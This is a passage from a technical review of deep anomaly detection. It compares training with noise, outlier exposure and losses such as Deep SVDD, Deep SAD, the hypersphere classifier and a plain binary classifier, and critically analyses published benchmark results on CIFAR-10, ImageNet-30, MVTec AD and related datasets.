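In theory, then, training an ordinary classifier against random noise could produce a one-class detector. This works well with a single reading, because about one noise point in five lands in the accepted interval from −2.04 to 2.04, and the classifier can learn the boundary from the many others that land just outside it.

With ten independent readings, only about one noise point in eight million has all ten inside that interval. Doubling the interval's width for every reading raises this to about one in 8,000. With a hundred readings, only one noise point in 10³⁹ falls inside even the doubled intervals, so no realistic training set would include one. Almost any boundary between the normal data and the distant noise then classifies every training example correctly.

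A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Even if each number could only be low or high, there would be about 10⁹²⁵ combinations. Random pixels look like television static, so a network can separate them from airplanes by detecting static. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that such a classifier is unlikely to learn anything useful about pictures of other objects.

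Some researchers still choose uniform noise as training anomalies because it seems neutral. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) uses it for network data with 119 dimensions and calls it "the simplest and most unbiased choice". The test anomalies in that experiment were also uniform noise, so the results could check the paper's theory about how fast the classifier's error falls but could not show how many real attacks the classifier would catch.

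Estimating the density directly avoids the need for noise samples, but it keeps the same reference distribution. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tried this with PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The AUC was 15.8%, which means the network usually gave the house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 pictures. The network's estimates may be partly at fault, since nobody knows the true density. But an image can also have a high density for reasons unrelated to what it shows, and a constant h₂ doesn't correct for that.

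### The origin of outlier exposure

The same paper introduced outlier exposure, which replaces noise with real examples from outside the normal data. Its general objective has two parts:

loss = (original loss on normal data) + λ × (outlier loss on auxiliary outliers)

The outlier loss, weighted by λ, depends on the detector. For PixelCNN++, it penalises the network unless the probability the network gives a normal image exceeds that of an outlier by a set margin. With random web images as outliers, the AUC on images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

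Most of the paper concerns classifiers trained on normal data with several labelled classes. Such a classifier already provides an anomaly score, because its highest class probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure strengthens this tendency by training the classifier to assign equal probability to every class when the input is an outlier. With ten classes, the ideal output for a random web image is 10% for each.

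Hendrycks and colleagues kept the test anomalies out of training and did not tune the method to them. Outlier exposure raised the average AUC from 89.3% to 97.8% with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as normal data. A classifier of newsgroup posts improved from 82.7% to 97.7% with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. The outliers did not have to resemble the test anomalies. For example, training a classifier of house numbers against photographs of natural scenes made it better at detecting letters from street signs and emojis.

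The likelihood ratio alone cannot explain that last result. It determines what an ideal classifier outputs where normal data or outliers have some density, but emojis may lie where neither does. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that an ideal classifier's output probability is undefined in such places. A real network's output there depends on the features it has learned, and training with natural scenes evidently led this network to learn features of house numbers that also helped it detect emojis.

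Not every set of outliers had this effect. Outliers made by adding noise to normal images did not help, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, which suggests that ten classes were too few. Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers for CIFAR-10. Average precision was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30, and only 0.2 points higher with 50.

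A detector learns little from outliers that are easy to separate from normal data by some irrelevant cue. In the text experiments, preprocessing the outliers to make them more similar to the normal data improved detection considerably. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the hardest test anomalies but made the detector slightly worse at recognising noise. Reweighting the outliers in effect moves the reference distribution towards the normal data and away from regions such as static.

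Normal examples among outliers collected from the web, such as airplanes when training an airplane detector, do little harm in the ideal case. If a share ε of the outliers follows the normal density, the ratio of normal to outlier density, h₁/h₂, cannot exceed 1/ε, but the order of the inputs stays the same. An airplane still ranks above a frog, though by a smaller margin. Changing the proportion of outliers to normal examples also preserves the order, though it shifts the threshold.

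Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what score the original outlier loss produces when training succeeds completely. Let p be the probability that an input is normal rather than an outlier, q the probability of its most likely class if it is normal, and K the number of classes. The highest class probability is then

p × (q − 1/K) + 1/K

This score mixes the likelihood ratio, which determines p, with the classifier's certainty about the class. Suppose K is 10 and an animal photograph has p = 0.9 but could equally be a cat or a dog, so q = 0.5. Its score is 0.46. A photograph with p = 0.6 and q = 0.95 is more likely to be an outlier, but it scores 0.61 and so ranks as more normal.

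One-class problems need a different loss because, with a single normal class, K and q are both 1 and the formula gives every input a score of 1.

### From a plain classifier to a hypersphere classifier

When the normal data has no class labels, the simplest option is to train an ordinary two-class network on normal data and outliers. Let y be 1 for a normal example and 0 for an outlier. The network computes features φ(x), and an output function *l* turns them into a probability that x is normal. The cross-entropy loss over *n* examples is

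loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [ *y*ᵢ log *l*(φ(*x*ᵢ)) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *l*(φ(*x*ᵢ))) ]

A normal example costs little if its probability is near 1, and an outlier costs little if its probability is near 0. In the plain classifier (BCE), *l* adds up the features with learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

*l*(φ(*x*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·φ(*x*) + *b*)))

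Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, kept the cross-entropy and changed only the output function:

*l*(φ(*x*)) = exp(−‖φ(*x*)‖²)

The probability is now 1 at the origin of the feature space and falls with distance in every direction. Substituting this into the cross-entropy gives the loss of the hypersphere classifier (HSC). For a normal example, −log exp(−‖φ(*x*)‖²) is simply the squared distance ‖φ(*x*)‖². For an outlier, the loss is −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(*x*)‖²)). Together,

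loss = (1/*n*) Σ [ *y*ᵢ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ)‖² − (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − exp(−‖φ(*x*ᵢ)‖²)) ]

Without outliers, every *y*ᵢ is 1 and the second term disappears, so the loss becomes (1/*n*) Σ ‖φ(*x*ᵢ)‖², which is the Deep SVDD loss with the centre *c* at zero. Deep SVDD uses a nonzero centre to prevent collapse, but HSC can use zero because its outlier loss penalises collapse.

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of −log(1 − exp(−0.1)), or about 2.35, while one at a squared distance of 4 has a loss of about 0.018. Per unit of squared distance, training pulls every normal example inwards with a strength of 1, but pushes the nearby outlier outwards with a strength of about 9.5 and the distant one with a strength of about 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on outliers that the network still confuses with normal data. The probability of being normal is one half at a squared distance of about 0.69,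 which corresponds to a sphere of radius 0.83.

The version of the loss that performed best replaces the squared distance with √(‖φ(*x*)‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly far from the centre. A normal example at a distance of 10 has a loss of about 9 instead of 100, so a few unusual normal pictures have less influence on the network.

### Deep SAD

HSC modifies an earlier method called Deep SAD. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep SAD for data that is mostly normal and unlabelled but includes a few known anomalies. Deep SAD applies Deep SVDD's squared distance to the unlabelled data and to any examples labelled as normal. For each known anomaly, it uses the inverse, 1/‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖², so anomalies near the centre produce a large loss. A weight η balances labelled against unlabelled examples, and the researchers found setting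 it to 1 worked well.

| Squared distance from the centre | Loss if normal | HSC loss if an outlier | Deep SAD loss if an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 10 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.25 |

Subtracting each anomaly's squared distance, instead of using its inverse, made training diverge because the network could lower the loss without limit by pushing anomalies further away. A hinge loss, which stops pushing once an anomaly is far enough out, was hard to optimise and performed worse.

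Because anomalies need not resemble one another, Deep SAD pushes them away from the centre without requiring them to cluster anywhere else. The Deep SAD paper describes this in terms of entropy, saying that the features of normal data should have low entropy and those of anomalies high entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

This removes one assumption about the anomalies but keeps the reference distribution. Suppose the network is flexible enough to set each input's distance separately. Deep SAD's loss pulls normal examples towards the centre and pushes anomalies away, so the best squared distance at each x would be proportional to √(h₂(x)/h₁(x)). HSC and the plain classifier minimise the same cross-entropy, so both would output the probability h₁(x)/(h₁(x) + h₂(x)) when the two groups have equal weight. All three methods would therefore rank inputs by the same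 likelihood ratio. With training anomalies from N(5,1), all three would classify the reading of −6 as normal, and HSC would place it almost exactly on the centre, at a squared distance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

### A half-space and a ball

Real networks train on limited data and cannot set each distance separately, so the shape of the region treated as normal in feature space still matters. The plain classifier uses a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an input can lie arbitrarily far from every normal example and still count as normal. HSC and Deep SAD use a ball around the centre, so anything far enough away in any direction counts as anomalous.

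Suppose a network's only feature is a multiple of the reading x plus a constant, and the training data has normal readings around 0 and outliers around 5. A plain classifier then accepts every reading below some value. HSC accepts only readings within an interval, so it also rejects readings that are low enough, even though training included no low outliers.

A slightly different network removes this protection. Let φ(x) be x − 2 when x is above 2, and zero otherwise, which is what a ReLU unit computes. HSC then accepts every reading below about 2.83, because all readings up to 2 land exactly on the centre. The network therefore maps a set of readings with no lower limit into a small ball. Ruff and colleagues introduced the spherical output in the 2021 paper to "enforce" a compact accepted region in input space. Liznerski and colleagues presented the same loss a year later and more accurately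 wrote "encourage".

The accepted region can also consist of separate pieces. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) analyses networks that, like ReLU networks, are linear within each of many small regions. Along any straight line through the input space, the Deep SVDD or Deep SAD score is a quadratic function within each region, and the flagged inputs form a finite number of intervals. So moving away from a normal image in a straight line can take an input out of the accepted region and later back into it. In their review, Ruff and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for places where a network maps anomalies close to normal data.

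Even so, the ball gives sensible results in a two-dimensional illustration by Liznerski and colleagues. When the training outliers surround the normal data, the plain classifier and HSC both learn suitable regions. When the outliers lie mostly to one side, HSC still accepts only a compact region around the normal data, but the plain classifier also accepts large empty areas on the other side. They found that the plain classifier did remarkably well with deep networks on photographs, even though HSC would be the natural choice based on the illustration.

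## How much do a few random outliers improve detection?

Most of the evidence that a plain classifier can beat specialised detectors on photographs comes from two papers by overlapping teams. Ruff and colleagues presented the first at a workshop in 2021, and Liznerski and colleagues extended it in 2022 with a stronger rival method, more datasets and a search for the best and worst single outlier. The two papers give identical scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 for detectors trained with the full set of outliers.

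### The design of the experiments

Both teams used the one-vs-rest test, with 128 normal images and 128 outliers in every batch. They trained ten networks per normal class, each with a different random seed, so each average covers 100 networks for CIFAR-10 and 300 for ImageNet-30.

The outliers came from the collections that Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2019. For ImageNet-30, the researchers left out whole categories, including all thirty test classes. Ruff and colleagues write that the outliers contain no examples of the test classes, but the researchers removed only the pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the 80 million web images, so other photographs of frogs or trucks may have stayed in.

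In the runs with the full set of outliers, no outlier appears twice. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 normal pictures, and each of the 200 passes through them uses an equal number of new outliers, so training on one class uses about a million outliers.

The researchers used the same network design for all the detectors they trained with outliers, so differences between those detectors come from the loss. On CIFAR-10, the design was a small five-layer network. CSI, the strongest competing one-class method, used the much larger ResNet-18, so a bigger network does not explain the classifier's higher score on that dataset.

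### Scores with the full set of outliers

| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | No | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Transformation prediction | No | 90.1% | 85.7% |
| CSI | No | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Transformation prediction | Yes | 95.6% | not reported |
| Deep SAD | Yes | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| HSC | Yes | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Focal-loss classifier | Yes | 95.8% | 97.5% |
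| Plain classifier (BCE) | Yes | 96.1% | 97.7% |

(Both papers list the 85.7% as a result with outliers, but Hendrycks and colleagues reached it with normal images alone.)

Comparing HSC with Deep SVDD shows the effect of the outliers most clearly, because HSC without outliers has essentially the same loss as Deep SVDD. On ImageNet-30, adding outliers raised the AUC from 61.1% to 97.3%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was almost as large, but the Deep SVDD figure there comes from the original 2018 paper rather than a new run.

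Deep SVDD is a weak baseline, however. BCE beat CSI by just 1.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet-30. CSI ranks a normal image and an anomaly in the wrong order in 5.7% of CIFAR-10 pairs, compared with 3.9% for BCE. On ImageNet-30 the error falls further, from 8.4% to 2.3%. Tack and colleagues ran CSI only once on ImageNet-30, but a six-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, given that BCE's own score for a class usually varied by less than a point between seeds.

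The small lead on CIFAR-10 is also uneven:

| Normal class | CSI | Transformation prediction with outliers | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 89.9% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Cat | 86.4% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Car | 99.1% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Horse | 98.7% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Truck | 95.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

Airplanes account for more than a third of BCE's gain over CSI, and CSI is still better on cars, horses and (by a tenth of a point) birds. Transformation prediction with outliers beats BCE on seven of the ten classes but has a lower average, mainly because of airplanes. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that specialised methods "seem unnecessary" for the best performance. The averages support this, but self-supervision still seems to help on most CIFAR-10 classes. They left a version of CSI that uses outliers to future work.

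The choice of loss hardly mattered among the simpler methods. BCE, HSC and the focal-loss classifier scored within 0.4 points of one another on both benchmarks. Data augmentation mattered more. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, HSC scored 96.1% with random cropping, mirroring, recolouring and added noise, and 91.8% without them. The lower score is below CSI's, even though HSC had the full supply of outliers.

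### An earlier attempt that failed

Hendrycks and colleagues tried nearly the same thing in 2019 and reached the opposite conclusion. Their classifier, trained against the same outlier collections, scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 56.1% on ImageNet-30, barely better than guessing. They reported that self-supervised training on normal images could outperform a fully supervised model.

Their classifier used the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. On ImageNet-30, Ruff and colleagues used the same loss, outliers and network design, and got 97.5%. They could not establish the cause of the difference because the code for the earlier experiment was not public. In their own runs, changing how strongly the loss favours difficult examples had little effect. They suggest that the earlier experiment may not have balanced normal images and outliers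 within each batch.

The two experiments drew on the same collection of outliers, so the outliers themselves can't explain the 41-point gap between the results. A poor result with outlier exposure may therefore be due more to how the network was trained than to the outliers.

### How many outliers are enough?

In the original 2018 paper on outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 web images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. Ruff and colleagues later tested far smaller sets, training detectors with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full supply of outliers, chosen at random. When they used fewer than 128 outliers, they repeated the images to fill the outlier half of each batch. With eight outliers, each one fills 16 places in a batch and appears 125,000 times over a CIFAR-10 run, though random cropping and recolouring make the copies differ.

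HSC did better than BCE with very few outliers, but BCE overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet-30. The two losses make a crossover likely, since HSC pulls normal images together whatever the outliers are, while BCE learns only from the contrast between normal images and outliers. The crossover comes surprisingly early, and soon after it the two methods perform about equally well.

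Ruff and colleagues report that a plain classifier needs 64 outliers to beat the state of the art on ImageNet-30, while Liznerski and colleagues report about 256. The figures differ because Ruff and colleagues' workshop paper compared the classifier with transformation prediction, at 85.7%, while the later paper compared it with CSI, at 91.6%. CSI had been public since 2020, so the workshop paper's claim was already out of date when it appeared. The better figure to use is 256, though the ImageNet-30 curves average five seeds instead of ten.

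With 256 outlier images, the classifier exceeds 91.6%, but it needs more to reach 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues describe 128 outliers as enough to be competitive with the best one-class methods, though their comparison again left out CSI.

These numbers apply when the normal data is a single class. When Liznerski and colleagues combined many classes into the normal data, the detectors needed more outliers to perform well.

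A small set is also easier to check by hand, because a person can look through 256 pictures but not a million. Liznerski and colleagues warn that web images may bias a detector towards flagging certain kinds of people or things. They acknowledge that the collection of 80 million images contains offensive labels, and say they used it to keep their results comparable with earlier work.

### Outliers from a single class

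A random sample of 256 web images is small but varied. To test how much this variety matters, both teams replaced the web images with CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. For each seed, they picked *k* of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes at random and used all the images in those classes as outliers.

Even a single outlier class worked well. For example, a network trained to tell cars from beavers was a competitive car detector on a test that contained no beavers. Performance rose with more classes. This experiment also eases the worry about stray frogs and trucks among the web images, because the CIFAR-100 labels exclude pictures from the test classes, though some classes are still closely related, such as CIFAR-100's pickup trucks and CIFAR-10's trucks.

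The improvement could come from variety or quantity, because one CIFAR-100 class supplies 500 training images as outliers and ten classes supply 5,000. A cleaner test would compare 500 images of beavers with 500 images spread across all hundred classes. Liznerski and colleagues seem undecided about diversity, which they call important in the main text but "not as important as one may expect" in the appendix. There they argue that BCE already beats HSC with one class, so having many images is enough to get past the crossover. That shows which loss is better with 500 similar outliers, but not how much the lack of variety lowers AUC.

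In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues found that ten classes of outliers barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. That classifier had to separate a hundred kinds of normal image from everything else, while the car detector has only one, which may explain why outliers helped the car detector more. A cue learned from beavers, such as fur or the lack of straight edges, may be enough to reject most other animals when only cars are normal, but it would be of little use when half the normal classes are also animals.

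On handwritten digits, with letters as outliers, Ruff and colleagues found that HSC beat BCE however many classes of letters they used. The early crossover in favour of BCE therefore does not occur on every dataset.

### The best and worst single image

The most extreme result comes from training with just one outlier. Liznerski and colleagues wanted to know how much a single image could help or harm detection. Training a network for each of millions of candidates was impractical, so they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the better candidates and varies them.

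For each normal class, the search started with 64 random images from the outlier collection. Each image served as the only outlier in its own training run, and its fitness was the AUC of the resulting detector on the test set. In each of 50 rounds, the algorithm chose the next 64 candidates by repeatedly picking three at random and keeping the fittest. It then replaced roughly half of them with images that had similar pixels, and trained and tested again. Each search took about 3,300 trials, each with two seeds. To reduce computation, the researchers cut training to 30 passes through the data, dropped most of the random alterations, and used only the first ten ImageNet-30 classes as normal data. The anomalies still came from all the other classes. They ran the search once for the best image and once for the worst.

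| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, BCE | Ten ImageNet classes, HSC | Ten ImageNet classes, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Worst found | 43.3% | 31.6% | 39.2% | 26.3% |

In their abstract, Liznerski and colleagues describe the 79.3% as "decent performance" from one well-chosen outlier. It is well above the 61.1% that Deep SVDD reached across all thirty classes, but well below the scores of transformation prediction and CSI, which need no outliers. HSC reached the 79.3%, while the plain classifier, the paper's main subject, reached 75.5%.

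More importantly, nobody could choose such an image in practice. The search selected it by its AUC on the test set, which requires labelled examples of the anomalies the detector is supposed to find. The score is also optimistic because the best result from thousands of trials, with two seeds each, is partly due to luck. Even so, it isn't a strict upper limit. When the researchers tried random images without the evolutionary steps, they found outliers for BCE that averaged 77.8% on the ImageNet classes, slightly more than the algorithm had found.

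Results with the worst images are more relevant to someone who picks an outlier blindly. With those images, BCE averaged 26.3% on the ImageNet classes, far below chance. For dragonflies, switching from the best single image to the worst lowered BCE's score from 84.8% to 13.6%. HSC also fell below chance, but its worst score was higher than BCE's for every class tested. Its best score was usually higher too, though BCE did better on ambulances, digital clocks and bikinis.

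Among the chosen images, the worst outliers more often shared colours with the normal class, which suggests what goes wrong. If the normal data is dragonflies, mostly on green leaves, and the only outlier is a picture of a lawn, the network may learn to treat large areas of green as a sign of an anomaly. It will then give some dragonflies higher scores than anomalies such as parking meters. With many outliers of different colours, green is no longer a useful cue, so the network has to learn another. This may be why the results of Liznerski and colleagues conflict with earlier findings, from experiments with many more outliers, that outliers close to the normal data are the most useful.

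The best images for HSC were also more consistent than those for BCE. For ships, HSC's were all brownish outdoor photographs, while BCE's included greenery, stylised text and a picture that was mostly sky. Liznerski and colleagues explain that HSC can already detect some anomalies because it pulls the normal images together, so the most useful outlier is one it would otherwise miss. For HSC, the best single image improved detection about as much as 32 random ones.

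### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*RODEO* (2025) includes the closest recent comparison. It concerns detectors that must withstand adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes designed to fool a network. Training for this tends to lower performance on unaltered images. In the 2019 experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, it cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.8% to 84.2%. The scores are therefore not comparable with the 96.1% for BCE, but they can be compared with one another:

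| Outliers used for CIFAR-10 | AUC on unaltered images | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4% | 15.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Outliers adapted to the normal data | 87.4% | 70.2% |

Generic photographs again worked far better than noise as outliers. Adapting the outliers to the normal data barely improved detection on CIFAR-10 but clearly improved it on medical scans.

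*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises the more basic objection that when the outliers come from a different dataset than the normal data, a detector may learn to tell the datasets apart instead of the objects. This can't be the main explanation for the scores above, because the anomalies in a one-vs-rest test come from the same dataset as the normal images. A network that had learned only to recognise CIFAR-10 pictures would score about 50%.

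But the two benchmarks also make this mistake unusually easy to avoid. The collection of 80 million web images originally contained the CIFAR pictures, and the outliers for ImageNet-30 come from ImageNet itself. Normal data and outliers therefore have similar resolution and style, so the network has to use what the pictures show. If a company trained on images from its own camera and took outliers from the web, the network could separate the two much more easily by resolution or style.

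Outlier exposure may also have a drawback that one-vs-rest tests do not measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment with a classifier of several normal classes, averaged over three seeds. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image, including house numbers and textures, but made the network worse at handling familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise or blur. The corresponding failure in an anomaly detector would be a false alarm whenever the lighting changes. The normal test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30 come from the same source as the training images, so a high AUC on those datasets does not show whether a detector has this problem.

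None of these three studies repeats the original comparison of BCE with HSC. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) comes closer, although it uses known faults instead of random outliers. Detectors that used no labelled faults were the best choice until at least 20 to 50 faults were available for training, and the number of faults mattered more than their share of the data. With more faults than that, ordinary supervised classifiers did best on data with few features, but semi-supervised methods did better in every case tested with more features. On photographs, which have thousands of dimensions, the plain classifier was instead ahead after a few dozen outliers.

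## Why are random images so informative, and where does the effect stop?

A plain classifier trained with only 64 random photographs as outliers can detect most objects that are not airplanes, even though so few photographs cannot represent them all. Ruff and colleagues suggest that this works because photographs carry information at many scales. A picture of a beaver on a riverbank contains the fine texture of fur, the edges of legs and stones, the animal's outline and the colours of the scene. If each of these differs from what airplane pictures contain, one outlier gives the network many separate examples of what is not an airplane.

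The design of image networks makes it plausible that a few random images can be so informative. Early layers apply the same small filters at every position, and later layers respond to larger areas. A 32 × 32 picture contains 900 overlapping patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so 64 pictures contain 57,600, although far fewer are really different because neighbouring patches look alike. Patches of a handwritten digit vary far less, since the digit consists of a few strokes of similar width on an empty background.

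### The blurring test

To test the explanation, Ruff and colleagues trained HSC and BCE on ImageNet-30 with 64 random outliers, which they blurred increasingly strongly. Blurring removes fine detail first and leaves large shapes and colours. AUC fell quickly with even slight blurring, and HSC did better than BCE under strong blurring. AUC fell similarly on CIFAR-10 with 128 outliers. On MNIST, HSC beat BCE at every degree of blurring and still performed well. They took this as evidence that outliers are so informative because of the multiscale structure of natural images.

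But AUC could also have fallen because the researchers blurred only the outliers, while the normal images and all the test images stayed sharp. A network can therefore separate the two training groups by sharpness alone. In the test, frogs are as sharp as airplanes, so a network that had learned only this cue would score about 50%. AUC would drop even if fine detail carried no information about objects. HSC's advantage under strong blurring fits both explanations, because HSC still pulls normal images together when the outliers are useless.

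MNIST is a weak control. A network could also tell sharp digits from blurred letters, but HSC performs competitively on MNIST with a single outlier, so worse outliers could not lower its performance much.

Detectors pick up cues of this kind in practice. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a simple one-class detector that compares the raw pixels of a product photograph with those of its nearest training images. It had an F1 score of 0.92 on five categories of MVTec AD (F1 combines the share of defects caught with the share of alarms that are real), but part of its anomaly score came from irrelevant fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths images as it shrinks them, image quality improved, but F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore,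 a much more sophisticated detector, also got noticeably worse.

### Filtering every image

The blurring test would be fairer if it also blurred the normal and test images, so that sharpness no longer separated the groups. Liznerski and colleagues did this when they searched for the best and worst single outlier. Mathematically, an image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies change slowly across the picture and carry its colours and large shapes, while high frequencies carry edges and texture. For CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter kept only the 16 lowest of 1,024 frequency components, which left mostly blurred colour. The high-pass filter removed the lowest 196 and left something like a line drawing. They repeated the search for each version of the data.

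| Best single outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, BCE | Ten ImageNet classes, HSC | Ten ImageNet classes, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered images | 77.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |
| Low frequencies only | 77.5% | 68.5% | 77.2% | 73.8% |
| High frequencies only | 68.8% | 66.4% | 75.0% | 77.3% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the high frequencies barely lowered HSC's score, but removing the low frequencies lowered it by 8.9 percentage points, to near BCE's level. Liznerski and colleagues infer that HSC focuses on low frequencies and that BCE cannot exploit the useful information in them. On the ImageNet classes, HSC showed a weaker version of this pattern, while BCE did slightly better with only high frequencies than with complete images.

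They also describe HSC as generally less affected by filtering. But in their results for the ImageNet classes, HSC's best and worst scores all changed more than BCE's. HSC's worst scores were still much higher, at 44.6% against BCE's 26.1% with low frequencies only.

These results fit poorly with the multiscale explanation. Once sharpness was no longer a cue, HSC got nearly the full benefit of the best outlier from colour and coarse shape, so the contrast between sharp and blurred images probably caused much of the steep fall in the blurring test. A single image chosen by a search may, however, behave differently from 64 random ones. Both methods also learned something from high frequencies alone, which supports the weaker claim that photographs offer several kinds of useful cue and that a network can often manage without some of them.

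Detectors can also do fairly well on these benchmarks using only coarse cues. Škvára and colleagues built a detector for CIFAR-10 airplanes that only counts blue pixels and treats pictures with fewer of them as more anomalous. Its AUC was 68%, comparable with the trained detectors in their study and higher than Deep SVDD's published 61.7% for airplanes. A detector can therefore reach 68% on this test without recognising an airplane, although blue sky cannot account for BCE's 96.4%.

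### Where random images stop helping

Liznerski and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on data where they expected it to help less. The table gives their results with the full set of outliers:

| Test | Normal data | Deep SVDD (no outliers) | HSC | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One digit | 95.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One kind of clothing | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| CUB | One species of bird | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
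| CIFAR-10, leave-one-class-out | Nine classes | 52.2% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-30, leave-one-class-out | 29 classes | 49.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| DTD | One kind of texture | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| MVTec AD | One intact product or material | 64.0% | 70.1% | 66.1% |

(For Deep SVDD on MNIST, the paper's summary table gives 97.6%, but the scores for the ten digits average 95.8%.)

The outliers for MNIST were handwritten letters, and those for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, were CIFAR-100 photographs converted to greyscale. One-class training already works well on such simple images, so outliers add little. The number of outliers hardly affected HSC, but BCE needed many to perform comparably, because a few greyscale photographs of trees and animals contain little that would help a plain classifier tell a coat from a shirt.

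The averages on Fashion-MNIST are nearly equal, but the results for individual classes differ widely. BCE with outliers reached 91.7% on sandals, where Deep SVDD reached 75.1%, but 89.8% on ankle boots, where Deep SVDD reached 98.2%. BCE did worse than Deep SVDD on six of the ten classes.

When several classes are normal, as in leave-one-class-out, the detectors needed more outliers to perform well, and even with the full set they scored far below their one-vs-rest results. Cues such as fur stop being useful once cats, dogs and horses also count as normal, and the held-out class may closely resemble a normal one. On CIFAR-10, BCE scored 92.0% with ships as the anomaly but 77.0% with deer, which look a lot like horses.

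It is less certain how many more outliers this setting requires. These runs used fewer training passes and fewer random alterations of the images than the one-vs-rest experiments, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers also call BCE the best method for leave-one-class-out. That holds on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-30 BCE had the lowest average of the four end-to-end methods trained with outliers. The gap was only 0.6 points, with two seeds per class.

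CUB contains 200 species of bird, so a detector trained on one species has to reject 199 others. Random images still raised the score by about 25 points over Deep SVDD. On DTD, which has 47 kinds of texture such as "cracked" and "braided", the gain was about 16 points. The number of outliers made little difference there, so a few random images seem to provide most of the benefit.

Liznerski and colleagues attribute the lower scores to finer distinctions between classes in CUB and subtler anomalies in DTD. Scarce normal data may also have contributed, since each CUB species has only 30 training images and each DTD texture 40, compared with about 1,300 for an ImageNet class.

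On MVTec AD, a dataset of product defects, the number of random images had almost no effect on performance. With all the random images, HSC averaged about 70% and BCE 66%, while PatchCore, published in 2022, reached around 99%. Even the untrained PRISM did far better than HSC. BCE did worse than Deep SVDD in eight of the fifteen categories.

HSC's lead over BCE is weak evidence that HSC handles uninformative outliers better. The comparison used only two trained networks per category, and for wood, BCE's two scores had a standard deviation of 20.6 points. On screws, BCE beat HSC by 62.0% to 41.9%.

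Tiles were an exception to the general failure. BCE scored 95.5% on them, compared with 63.7% for Deep SVDD. This may be because damage to a tile's regular speckled surface adds lines and patches that also occur in ordinary photographs, while a slightly bent screw thread does not.

### What the failures have in common

Random images help when the test anomalies differ from the normal data in the same broad way as the random images do. Multiscale structure alone cannot explain these results, because the random images used for MVTec AD had just as much fine and coarse structure as those used for ImageNet-30, where they helped greatly. The relationship between the outliers and the test anomalies changed between the two benchmarks.

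In a one-vs-rest test, this condition usually holds. If cars are normal, training need not have included any frogs. But a frog picture, like nearly every outlier, is an ordinary photograph of some other object, so a feature that separates cars from thousands of random objects will probably separate them from frogs too.

Random web images may not help a classifier detect a scratched screw, which differs from intact ones only in a small detail. A picture of a scratched screw is unusual among intact screws, but it may be far more unusual among random web images, so the ratio of normal to outlier density can be high. When it is, a classifier that approximates this ratio will accept the scratched screw, just as the N(5,1) guess accepted a reading of −6. Adding more web images doesn't fix this, because it only improves the estimate of the same unhelpful reference distribution.

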